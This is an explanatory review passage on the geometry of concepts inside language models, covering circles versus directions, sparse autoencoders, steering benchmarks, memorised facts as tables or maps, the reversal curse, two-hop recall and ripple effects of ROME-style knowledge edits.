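### The circle and the calculation

The same model doesn't seem to use the calendar circle for the addition itself. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the part of the activation that carries the result from a month prompt into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum (or that sum plus 100) in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a month prompt, the model answered February.

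The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They use the number circles described earlier. At the position where the model gives its answer, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find the calendar circle until layers 22 to 25. Steering in layer 28 therefore moves an already computed answer around the calendar circle.

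For some tasks a straight line is enough. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The numbers lay on a curve in its activations, but the comparison relied mostly on one direction for each number:

1. At the first number, the model represents its size along a single direction. One attention head copies this to the position of the second number, where it arrives along a new direction, v₁.
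2. The second number y₂ already has its own direction there, v₂, nearly at right angles to v₁. The residual stream adds the two, giving v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂), where f₁ and f₂ convert the numbers to positions along the two directions.
3. Six neurons in the next MLP compare the numbers within limited ranges, and six in the one after combine the results into a verdict on which number is larger.

Moving the activation around the plane of v₁ and v₂, two dimensions out of 3,584, changed the model's answer predictably. The researchers say that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, but that the model may also reach it in other ways. They tested the full mechanism mainly on two-digit numbers. Even in this case, the calculation is not entirely linear, because the neurons divide the plane into regions.

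A straight line preserves the order of numbers, which is enough for finding the larger of two, but adding last digits requires a scale that returns to zero after nine, which a line can't provide. In the line-break task that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the model does seem to manipulate the curve itself. But models don't represent every ordered quantity as a curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar compared bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in three models. They found one-dimensional curves where the model could compute the quantity from the token itself. Where it had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

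### What autoencoders do to a curve

Sparse autoencoders describe activations as sums of directions, so their success might look like evidence against curves. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, explain why it isn't. An autoencoder can reconstruct a curve accurately in several ways:

- It captures the curve if a small, fixed group of features spans the space the curve occupies, and the same group is active at every point on it.
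- It shatters the curve if different features cover different stretches.
- In between lies what they call dilution, where many features overlap and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

To see when each occurs, they built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and varied how many features an autoencoder could use at once. The autoencoder captured the shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, it split shapes among features it also used for other shapes, and with more, the features became redundant.

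In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, all five kinds of autoencoder tested spread each curve across many features. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a curve well beyond the number of dimensions it occupied. On the curve representing years, some features tracked the last digit and so fired once per decade, while others tracked the decade. Steering with one of these features would push the activation off the curve.

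Grouping the fragments recovers some of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues had the most success grouping features that fire together unusually often or unusually rarely. Grouping features that point in similar directions, which had first revealed the weekday circle, worked less well because features covering different parts of a curve can point in different directions. Their method recovered temperature and colour without being given those concepts in advance, and it also found an unexpected curve for how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

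An autoencoder can work well even if the model represents concepts as curves. But finding features that match fragments of a curve doesn't prove that the model uses the whole curve. If the model has seven separate states for the days of the week, as Gupta and colleagues concluded, one feature per day is a reasonable description that omits only how the days are arranged.

### Separating the straight part from the curved part

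The best evidence for directions comes from an attempt to divide each activation in two. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, start from a simple geometrical fact. Take an activation

h = 3c + p

where c is a direction for France and p is a point on a weekday circle centred on zero, in a plane at right angles to c. Making France slightly stronger moves h along c, the way 3c already points. Changing the day slightly moves h along the circle, at right angles to p. These two small movements span the tangent space, the flat space that touches the set of possible activations at h. Projecting h onto it keeps 3c and removes p, and the remainder, called the normal part, is p.

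The researchers estimated the tangent space by varying the input tokens' vectors slightly and calculating the effect on later layers, so the method doesn't require a list of the model's concepts. They first tested it on a small network trained to copy a sparse list of numbers and to add on a clock face with 53 hours. With only the tangent part, the network still copied almost perfectly, but its additions fell to chance. With only the normal part, it still added perfectly but copied badly.

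They then applied the J-lens, Anthropic's linear method for reading words from an activation, to three language models. They measured how high the relevant word ranked in six sets of tests.

- In Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent part alone gave better readings than the whole activation in five sets. The exception was poetry, where it did equally well.
- In OLMo-2 7B and Llama-3.2 3B, the tangent part did better on multilingual text, typing errors and word associations, and equally well on poetry. The normal part alone did worse on all four.
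- Intermediate steps in arithmetic were different. In OLMo the normal part gave better readings than the whole activation, while in Llama each part alone did worse than the two together.

On questions that require several factual steps, the result varied by model. Overall, most of what the J-lens can read lies in the straight part. The main exception is a task where other researchers had already found curves.

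I don't think this shows that most of a model's knowledge lies along straight lines. The J-lens is a linear tool, so it may miss information that a curve carries. The split also depends on where zero is. A straight line that misses the origin has a constant offset, and the method counts any part of that offset perpendicular to the line as belonging to the normal part, even though nothing is curved. Mackey and colleagues argue that the transformer's rescaling step makes zero a natural centre, but they describe the split as a heuristic that only partly isolates the linear components.

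### Rays and curves together

Both kinds of evidence fit a mixed model, in which an activation is a sum of a few rays and a few points on curves or surfaces:

h ≈ a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + p₁ + p₂ + …

Each c is a direction whose coefficient can grow or shrink, and each p is a point on a low-dimensional shape such as the weekday circle. The activation at "Monday" in a French text might contain a direction for French and a point on that circle. Bhalla and colleagues use the same sum and note that the direction account is the special case where every shape is a ray.

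Fel, Jacobs and colleagues built autoencoders to match this model in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). These autoencoders group features into blocks and limit how many blocks are active, but let the features within an active block vary freely. On artificial sums of known shapes, each block recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in its shape, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary autoencoder. In the image model DINOv3, the blocks also gave a more compact description of the activations, and most of the concepts they found had two to four dimensions. This favours the mixed model for vision but is only indirect evidence about language.

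Mathematically, the two accounts are closer than they sound. A point on the weekday circle at angle θ is cos θ · u₁ + sin θ · u₂, a sum of two fixed directions. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes any such curve or surface in this form:

φ(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + f₂(z)u₂ + … + f_d(z)u_d

where z is the concept's value, such as a year, and a linear probe can read each f from the activation. Curves are therefore compatible with linear probes and with superposition. Bending can even make linear reading easier. If the years from 1950 to 2020 lay on a straight line, the reading along any direction could only rise or only fall with time, so none could be high for the 1980s and low on both sides. In Llama 2 7B, the curve for the release dates of songs, films and books bends enough to make the decades roughly separable in this way. Steering along it also influenced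 the release years the model gave.

The direction account and the concept-space account are equivalent when the shape is a ray, or when the coefficients f₁, f₂ and so on can vary independently, so that every combination means something. Over short distances they are nearly equivalent whatever the shape. On the circle of weekdays, which has a radius of 1, the midpoint between two neighbouring days is 0.90 from the centre, so it is close to the circle, while the midpoint between Tuesday and Friday is only 0.22 from the centre. The accounts disagree where the coefficients constrain each other over a long stretch. On the circle, the squares of the two coefficients must add up to 1, so a point with coefficients 0.2 and 0.1 doesn't represent any day under the concept-space account, but is a weak mixture under the direction account.

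### Steering open-ended text

Most of these experiments examine a single word of output. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods of locating a concept by using each to steer models as they answered general instructions. The researchers sampled points from the shapes each method recovered, mixed them into the activations, and had another model judge the replies. The score, out of 2, combines how clearly the concept appears, how fluent the reply is, how well it follows the instruction, and how many different examples of the concept turn up.

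They tested curves only on the days of the week, because the fitting method needs an ordered list. The flat subspaces in the table, which need not pass through zero, came from data with some days missing.

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Single direction (difference of averages) | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
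| Best flat subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Curve through all the days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days missing | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |

A single direction did worst in all three models. But when the curve had the same gaps in its data as the flat subspaces, it tied with the best of them in Gemma and lost in the other two models. One of those two was the Llama model in which Wurgaft and colleagues had found a clear advantage for curves. The two results are compatible, because a method can score well on this benchmark by producing a good variety of days, whether or not they appear in order along a path.

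Much of the advantage of flat subspaces came from centring them on the concept's average activation. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, random points scattered around that average scored 1.39 across all six concepts, compared with 1.04 for a single direction and 1.59 for the best flat subspace. Appapogu and colleagues think this may indirectly support the idea that concepts are prototypes, which is close to Gärdenfors's view. But the random points did much worse in the larger models, so the average alone is not enough.

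In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) tested paths in open-ended dialogue. They recorded average activations for about 2,000 characters in three models and steered from one character to another, either in a straight line or along a smoothed route through similar characters. For the quarter of pairs whose routes bent most, the curved route in Llama-3.1-8B gave more consistent replies, with an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the straight line. Personality scores also moved in the right direction at 69 per cent of steps, compared with 52 per cent for the straight line. For the quarter whose routes bent least, the two methods did about equally well. Human raters gave the curved route 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness and the straight one 3.41.

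The concept-space account predicts this pattern, but the curved route again passes close to activations that the model produces. Jumping from one real character to the next, without a smooth curve, already raised consistency to 0.67. It helped less with the personality scores, which moved in the right direction at 58 per cent of steps, so the smooth curve does seem to help.

A decisive experiment would test a property of whole replies, such as how flattering they are. Researchers would collect activations from blunt and very flattering conversations but leave out moderately flattering ones, with enough examples on either side of this gap to estimate a curve. They would then steer the model across the gap in a middle layer, following the predicted curve, a straight line, or a control path that bends as far as the curve but in a random direction. All three paths would need the same endpoints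 and the same strength of intervention. Judges who did not know which path produced which reply would rate how flattering and how natural each reply was.

If only the predicted curve produced natural, moderately flattering replies, the shape itself would be guiding behaviour, because the curve was predicted without the withheld activations and could not have succeeded by passing through known examples. If the straight line worked as well, even though the withheld activations lay well away from it, a direction would be enough to steer flattery, whatever shape the activations form.

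## Whether memorised facts form a table or a map

Weekdays, months and numbers have an order that appears throughout ordinary text, so it isn't very surprising that a model arranges them in a ring or along a curve. Many facts have no such pattern. You can't tell from the names "Portugal" and "Spain" that the two countries share a border, so a model has to memorise it. A lookup table suits facts like this, and they are the hardest case for the concept-space account.

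### Four countries in a row

In a summary for non-specialists, Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare two ways of remembering which countries are neighbours: a two-column list of pairs, and an atlas that gives each country a location. To see the difference, suppose a model learns only that Portugal borders Spain, Spain borders France, and France borders Belgium.

Associative memory gives every country u an arbitrary vector Φ(u) and scores a pair (u, v) as Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where W is the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all stated pairs, in both orders. If the vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, stated pairs score 1 and all others score 0.

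Geometric memory drops W and scores a pair as Φ(u) · Φ(v), so neighbours score highly only if the vectors have the right arrangement. To find such an arrangement, write the facts as a 4 × 4 matrix M, with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 everywhere else. An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers, here one per country, that M merely rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvalues of M are 1.618, 0.618, −0.618 and −1.618. Keep the eigenvectors (of length one) for the two positive eigenvalues, and multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue. Every country then has two coordinates:

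Portugal (0.473, 0.473), Spain (0.765, 0.292), France (0.765, −0.292), Belgium (0.473, −0.473)

The score for Portugal and France is 0.473 × 0.765 − 0.473 × 0.292 = 0.22, although no fact mentioned them together.

| Pair | Steps apart | Score in the table | Score on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal–Spain | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Portugal–France | 2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Portugal–Belgium | 3 | 0 | 0.00 |

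The new relation appears because Portugal and France share a neighbour. Multiplying M by itself counts the two-step routes between countries, and multiplying by M again counts the three-step routes. These products have the same eigenvectors as M, but the larger eigenvalues dominate more with each multiplication. The eigenvalue 1.618 is 2.6 times 0.618, while its cube is 18 times the cube of 0.618. Vectors built from the leading eigenvectors therefore contain information about longer routes.

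Dropping the two eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues makes the scores less accurate. True neighbours score only 0.50, and a model that treated 0.22 as weak evidence of a border might wrongly output that Portugal borders France. Spain even scores 0.67 with itself, so the network needs some other way to avoid listing Spain as its own neighbour. Bringing back the two eigenvectors would restore the table's scores exactly. A network can therefore lie anywhere between the two kinds of memory, depending on which eigenvectors its vectors retain.

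A map of this kind also shows only that two things are close, not how they are related. The example has a single relation, bordering, but in a map of people, a score of 0.22 would not show whether two of them were colleagues or cousins.

### The path-star experiments

Noroozizadeh and colleagues looked for such maps in transformers trained from scratch on a "path-star" graph, in which many separate arms of equal length extend from one root. Each node is a single arbitrary token. The graphs had up to 50,000 nodes and up to 10,000 arms. Some training examples each stated one link, and together they covered every link in both directions. Others gave the last node of an arm and asked for the path to it from the root. The researchers used 75 per cent of the arms for these path questions and kept the rest for testing, so training included the test arms only as separate links.

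Choosing the first node after the root is the hard part, since each later node follows from the one before by a single memorised link. If the model stored these links in a table, it would have to trace the arm backwards from its end, one lookup at a time, and it would receive no training signal about whether the intermediate lookups were right. The number of possible lookup sequences grows exponentially with the length of the arm, so finding the right one should take impractically long.

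The researchers also trained models on the first node alone, so that the easier nodes could not help. These models still chose correctly for up to 100 per cent of the unseen arms, whereas guessing on the largest graphs would succeed once in 10,000 tries. Mamba, which does not use attention, also succeeded. When the researchers instead put a new path-star graph in the prompt, transformers failed even with two arms.

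The learned vectors suggest how the models did it. The last node of each arm was closer to the first node of the same arm than to the first nodes of other arms, so the model could pick the nearest first node. When the researchers froze the token vectors at their random starting values, the transformer failed even after 50,000 passes through the training data. They call this evidence preliminary, which is reasonable because freezing the vectors may also impair a network in other ways.

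The same clusters formed when the researchers trained a model only on single links. Further training on first nodes then produced high accuracy on unseen arms, though it soon collapsed again. The model can therefore build at least part of the map before any task requires it to find a path.

### Why would a network build a map?

It is natural to suppose that something in training forces the network to build a map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider four candidates and reject them all:

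- Path questions might reward a map. But maps also form when the model learns only single links.
- The network might lack room for a table. But with its token vectors frozen, the same small network can memorise the same small graphs as a table. Maps also form in wide networks without weight decay or dropout, two standard ways of discouraging memorisation.
- Training might find a map sooner. But on tiny graphs, a wide network with frozen vectors formed a table in about two training steps, while a map took about 100.
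- A map might be more compact. A table needs an entry for every link and a map needs a vector for every node, but a path-star graph has just one more node than it has links. By the researchers' informal estimates, the two kinds of memory differ in size by at most a factor of two.

Their own explanation starts from a much simpler model, similar to Node2Vec, a method that places the nodes of a graph in a space. The simpler model uses the same table of vectors for input and output, with no matrix between them. The researchers gave each node 100 coordinates, more than enough for the model to represent every eigenvector of the small graphs. After training on single links, it kept only a few of the leading ones. For a cycle it kept two, which place the nodes in a circle. The waves that arranged the weekdays in a ring earlier were also eigenvectors.

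This preference for leading eigenvectors is a form of spectral bias. Each training step changes the matrix of vectors V by ηCV, where η is the learning rate and C depends on the model's current errors. During training, the minor eigenvectors fade from V while the leading ones remain. C comes to map those leading eigenvectors to zero, so CV shrinks to zero and the vectors stop changing. Noroozizadeh and colleagues support this account with measurements and a partial proof.

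But the simple model can't form an ordinary table, so its behaviour doesn't explain why a transformer, which could form either, ends up with a map, and the researchers leave that question open. They also find that transformers' maps are less tidy than the simple model's, and conjecture that a transformer's memory is a mixture of map and table.

The outcome also depends on ordinary training settings. For a cycle of 15 nodes, larger starting vectors and a low learning rate produced a pure table. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay made it more like a map. The experiments show that a network can turn separate facts into a map without being explicitly trained to, but not that it always will.

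### Graphs that stay tables

Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, report several cases where no map appeared. They trained eight-layer transformers on 60-node graphs until the models named a valid next node more than 99.9 per cent of the time, then correlated the distances between the final activations with the number of steps between the nodes.

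| Graph | Correlation with distance in the graph |
|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 |
| Cycle | 0.04 |
| Three links per node | 0.33 |
| Small world (mostly local links, with some long shortcuts) | 0.63 |

The models had memorised all four graphs almost perfectly, but the distances did not reflect the chain or the cycle at all. Training on walks through the graph instead of single steps gave much the same pattern.

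The result for the cycle is weaker than it looks. Its links ran one way, so neighbouring nodes were one step apart in one direction and 59 in the other, while the distance between their activations is the same both ways. If the correlation includes both directions, even activations arranged in a perfect circle would have a correlation of zero. The chain doesn't have this problem, because Reddy and colleagues left out pairs with no route between them. They also repeated the experiment with two-way links and found the same ranking of graphs.

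They argue that a map appears only when the task makes the nodes hard to interchange. A simpler possibility is that a map appears when nodes share answers. In a small-world graph, nearby nodes have several neighbours in common, so the model has to produce similar outputs for them. In a one-way chain, no two nodes have the same next node, so training creates no pressure to bring any pair together. This would also help explain why Noroozizadeh and colleagues needed links in both directions for their large graphs, since two-way links give nodes two steps apart a common neighbour. It can't be the whole explanation, because their tiny transformers formed maps from one-way links too.

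If shared answers matter, some kinds of real knowledge should be more like a map than others. Birthplaces could draw people together on a map because many people share one, while facts about marriage might stay closer to a table because few people have the same spouse.

### Facts stored in the vectors themselves

A vector can also hold the answers to questions about its subject. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations such as birthplace or occupation. They found that each subject's vector was roughly a sum of its answers:

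Φ(s) ≈ P₁a₁ + P₂a₂ + … + P_R a_R

Here aᵣ is the vector for the answer to relation r, and Pᵣ is a matrix that puts this answer in the part of the space used for that relation. The MLP then selects the part for the relation in the question.

To check that the MLP itself held no facts, the researchers froze it, generated a new set of random facts, and calculated the subject vectors that would encode them. The frozen MLP answered many questions about the new facts. An MLP that had memorised the old facts as keys and values could not have done this.

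When networks were trained that were too small to hold all the facts, 78 to 84 per cent of their wrong answers belonged to the right subject but the wrong relation, as if a model asked where someone was born had said where they died. In a network with frozen vectors and similar accuracy, these mistakes made up 39 per cent of errors, compared with 84 per cent. A model's mistakes can therefore help show how it stores facts.

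Ravfogel and colleagues call this geometric memory, but it differs from the path-star map. The facts are random, so the vectors can't reveal any the model hasn't seen. They say that storing the facts this way takes about as many parameters in total as storing them elsewhere in the network. Each vector is more like a record in a table, except that subjects with similar records should end up close together.

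The researchers looked for such records in five pretrained models, and linear probes on the subject's activation found some trace of the answers in all five. They then tested three of the models on a separate set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, using only facts each model knew. The probe ranked the right answer first in 53 to 55 per cent of cases, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. The probe worked best about three quarters of the way through the layers. Earlier MLPs could have looked up the record in a table and added it to the residual stream by then, so this result fits either kind of memory.

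### Facts that work in one direction

In the simplest kind of map, the link between two items u and v is the dot product of their embeddings, Φ(u) · Φ(v). The product is the same in either order, so a fact learned in one direction is also available in the other. A table can store the link from u to v without the reverse link, and language models often behave this way. A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to supply A when given B, a failure known as the reversal curse.

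In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'". Many of the facts appeared in both orders, so the models could learn that the relation was reversible. The test facts appeared in only one order, and the models had to answer in the other. Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, scored close to zero after ordinary next-word training.

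*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that such a test needs the correct inverse relation, because swapping the two names does not always give a valid statement. For example, if Anna is Ben's mother, then Ben is Anna's child, not her mother.

Training a model to fill in hidden words reduces the problem. On the invented celebrities, BERT-large trained this way reached 86.4 per cent, and Gemma reached 45.0 per cent when each training text began with a copy that had words hidden. Both models scored zero when the hidden words never included the name that answers the reversed question.

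Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked whether the improved models had one representation of each fact or two. The activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. In the decoder trained on texts with missing words, a linear probe could not distinguish steps between a fact and its reverse from steps between unrelated facts. They conclude that the models probably store two entries for each fact, though their tests could have missed a nonlinear connection.

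This is good evidence for something like a table. ROME's edits also worked in only one direction. Even the path-star transformers needed training on links in both directions to handle large graphs. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained them only on links leading away from the root, the models struggled to find paths in either direction.

The reversal curse may stem more from current designs and training methods than from neural networks in general. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, overcame it without reversed training data, with a design that learns to predict internal representations. Memory layers that kept concepts separate improved the results further.

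### Combining two facts

Another test, called two-hop recall, is to ask a model a question that needs two facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", and require an immediate answer. Models do much better if they can first write down the wife's name.

Ravfogel and colleagues give a theoretical reason. If every person has 10 relations, there are 1,000 possible three-step questions about each one. To answer them without writing out intermediate steps, a model needs either room in its vectors for all these answers or an MLP wide enough to look up any single fact at each step. If the model writes out an intermediate answer, that answer becomes a token it can look up like any other.

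Performance on such questions can be misleading. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year. A model might answer "United States" merely because her name and the country's often occur together, so they left out questions where the starting name and the answer might have appeared together in training.

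*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after training on invented facts, failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a likely cause in a small transformer trained on artificial facts. The model learned every fact separately and practised some two-step questions. It could answer a new two-step question only if it had already used that question's second fact as the second step of another question. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance, however long it trained.

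The model had identified the intermediate entity by layer 5 of 8, which left the remaining layers to retrieve the second fact. But when the model learned a fact in isolation, the lower layers retrieved it and the upper layers only turned the result into a word. The second fact was therefore stored in layers too early to be used. When Zhang and colleagues ran the model through the same four layers twice, it could answer all the types of question they tested. The stored facts look like a table that the model can use at only one stage of its calculation.

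Larger models do better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested them with questions about real facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?"

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four facts. Meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, raised the scores for Opus and Gemini by giving them more tokens to process before they answered. Without it, Gemini scored 46 and 18 per cent. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly, so there is a small chance that it sometimes reasoned without showing it. The steep rise since GPT-4 suggests that newer models do better still.

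Better scores on these questions are not evidence for a map. To name the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death, a model presumably looks up his age, 86, and then uses it to look up radon. No sensible map of concepts would put Tesla near radon. Anthropic's experiment with the spider and the ant also fits a chain of lookups, since changing the unstated animal changed the number of legs in the answer.

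Poor scores also don't prove that the facts are in a table. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the series that estimated how many bits a model can store, put all the necessary facts in the prompt. Each question listed three people's birth years and said which other people had been born in the same years. Even models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably do better than guessing among the three years. They had trouble combining the facts, since they did not have to recall anything from their weights. The reversal curse is therefore better evidence for a table.

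### A test on ordinary language

The path-star result comes from small models trained from scratch on a purely symbolic task, with one token per node and one kind of link. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result extends to natural language, where names span several tokens and the same fact can appear in many wordings.

A test could use invented towns connected by ferries. Researchers would write thousands of letters, news items and timetables that each mention a single route, and train an existing language model on them. Every town would appear equally often and in the same kinds of text, and no two towns would appear together unless a ferry connected them. The researchers would then test whether the model could identify, without writing down any steps, which of two towns was fewer crossings from a third.

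The researchers would also use RSA at each layer to compare the distances between towns' activations with the number of crossings between the towns. Looking up each town's neighbours in a table would give similar activations to towns two crossings apart, because they share a neighbour, so the comparison should focus on towns at least three crossings apart. If the model uses a single table lookup, the activations of towns three crossings apart should be no closer than those of towns six crossings apart. If it uses a map, the distances should keep growing with the number of crossings.

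Training a second model on the same towns with different ferry routes would show whether the distances came from the routes. Patching, which here means replacing one town's activation with that of a distant town, would show whether the model used those distances. If its answers about routes not described in the training text changed as the new position predicted, the model would be using a map built from facts it had learned one at a time.

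## What happens to related knowledge when one fact is edited

The ROME edit described earlier makes one MLP layer return a new value v for one subject's key k, and spills over to subjects whose keys overlap with k. Suppose that all keys have length one and that C, the matrix that records how keys vary together, is the identity. For another subject with key x, the edited layer returns

W′x = Wx + (v − Wk)(k · x)

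where k · x is the cosine of the angle between the two keys.

Say an edit moves Paris to Italy, and the keys for Lyon, Brussels and Osaka have cosines of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 with the key for Paris (invented numbers). The layer's output for Lyon then moves half as far as its output for Paris, the output for Brussels moves a fifth as far, and the output for Osaka stays where it was. This is deformation. If all four keys were at right angles, the same edit would move Paris alone, and the layer would behave like a catalogue. One mechanism can therefore produce either behaviour, depending on how training has arranged the keys. (In practice C is not the identity, and ROME's correction for it makes the layer more like a catalogue.)

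The model's answers may not reveal such a shift. Suppose that for Lyon the model scores "France" 10 points above "Italy", and that the edit shifts the gap between those scores for Paris by 16 points toward "Italy". If later layers pass the change on unaltered, Lyon's lead for "France" shrinks by 8 points to 2, and the model still answers "France". A benchmark that counts wrong answers would record no side effect, but a second edit of the same kind, perhaps to Marseille, could make the model answer "Italy" for Lyon too.

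Facts about the same subject overlap most. A transformer builds the vector at "Paris" only from the words up to that point, so "Paris is the capital of" and "Paris has a population of" give the layer the same key. After an edit, the layer returns the same new value for both prompts.

### Ripple effects

Editing one fact can leave facts that follow from it out of date, or alter facts that should stay the same. If an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the league he plays in should change, but his former team-mates' clubs should not. Logic determines which facts should change, and closeness between concepts is a poor guide. A smoothly deforming space would wrongly move the team-mates part of the way to Miami too.

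*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that tests for both failures. It contains 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular subjects, with about 19 to 27 test questions for each edit. The results include only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2 XL after edits by ROME, by MEMIT (an extension of ROME to many facts at once) and by MEND (a second network trained to produce local edits). The examples assume an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

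| Test | Example | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Prince is also that person's sibling | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Fact about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Question that leads to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Other facts about the subject, which should stay the same | Prince's mother | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

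Two more tests checked whether the edit applied to the subject's other names and whether the model could still identify Prince's existing siblings. The edit usually did apply to other names, with scores of at least 86.8 per cent in every setting. The editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 per cent over all six tests, depending on the model and the set of facts.

The last row of the table covers questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit and whose answers should not have changed. After the edit, it got more than 60 per cent of them wrong. ROME had lowered the same model's score on neighbouring subjects in the CounterFact tests by only 2.7 points. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Cohen and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the model had to write the right answer. But the difference is in the direction that the calculation predicts, since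 facts about one subject share nearly the same key.

They also sorted 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. After edits with ROME, LLaMA (a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta) gave the old answer in 20.5 per cent of the failures, wrote something like "unknown" in 45 per cent, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5 per cent. A catalogue that had missed a consequence would return the old answer. The results are weaker evidence against a catalogue than they appear, though, because the sample seems to include questions where the old answer was still right, and the model could fail those only by changing its answer.

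Limited reasoning ability doesn't explain the low scores. With its weights unchanged and "Imagine that" plus the new fact in its prompt, LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average than it did after ROME's edits. The model could work out many consequences of a fact in its prompt that it missed when the same fact was edited into its weights. That fits the earlier finding that a model may store a fact in layers too early for use in the second step of a question.

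Two papers from 2024 look for the cause in how facts overlap inside the model. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* finds that success on ripple-effect tests correlates with GradSim, a measure of how similar two facts' gradients are. Gradients are similar when training on either fact would push the model's weights in much the same direction. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* argues that ripple effects come mainly from correlations in the model's internal space, which can differ from the connections people would draw. On both views, an edit spreads to facts that overlap with the edited one inside the model, whether or not logic requires those facts to change.

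### Representation shattering

To see what an edit does to a whole arrangement of concepts, we need a model whose arrangement is known. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* trained a two-layer transformer on walks through an invented graph. The graph arranged the same 2,048 entities in three rings, each in a different random order. In each ring, eight relations linked each entity to its four nearest neighbours on either side. For example, one fact was that entity 567 comes right after entity 1154, going clockwise round the first ring.

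Before any edit, the model had learned something more like a map than a list of facts. It recalled between 94 and 99 per cent of the facts it had seen, and did equally well on relations it could only infer, such as an anticlockwise step when training had stated only the clockwise one. Its activations also formed rings in the right order.

The researchers then used ROME to replace a correct answer with an entity between one and four steps away from it, and measured the distortion as

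R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

D is the table of distances between the activations for every pair of entities before the edit, D′ is the same table after the edit, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If an edit increased every distance by 10%, R would be 0.1.

| Steps between old and new answer | Distortion R | Accuracy lost in the edited ring (points) | Accuracy lost in a ring the edit did not involve (points) |
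|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 21.93 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| 3 | 26.22 | 77.1 | 76.1 |
| 4 | 27.90 | 77.9 | 77.9 |

Distortion grows with the distance between the old answer and the new one, but not in proportion. On a circle of 2,048 points, moving the new answer from one step away to two almost exactly doubled the distance but made the distortion twelve times as large. Going from two steps to four doubled the distance again, but the distortion rose by only about a quarter.

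The last column is also evidence against smooth deformation, and it makes "shattering" a fair word for the damage. The three rings were independent, yet a ring that the edit didn't involve lost as much accuracy as the edited one. If concepts had moved in proportion to their closeness to the edited fact, the uninvolved ring should have lost less.

R alone cannot show whether the ring bent gently or its points scattered, because it measures how much the distances changed and not which ones. If two entities swapped places, R would be above zero even though the ring was intact. A direct test for deformation would plot how far each entity moved against its original distance from the edited entity.

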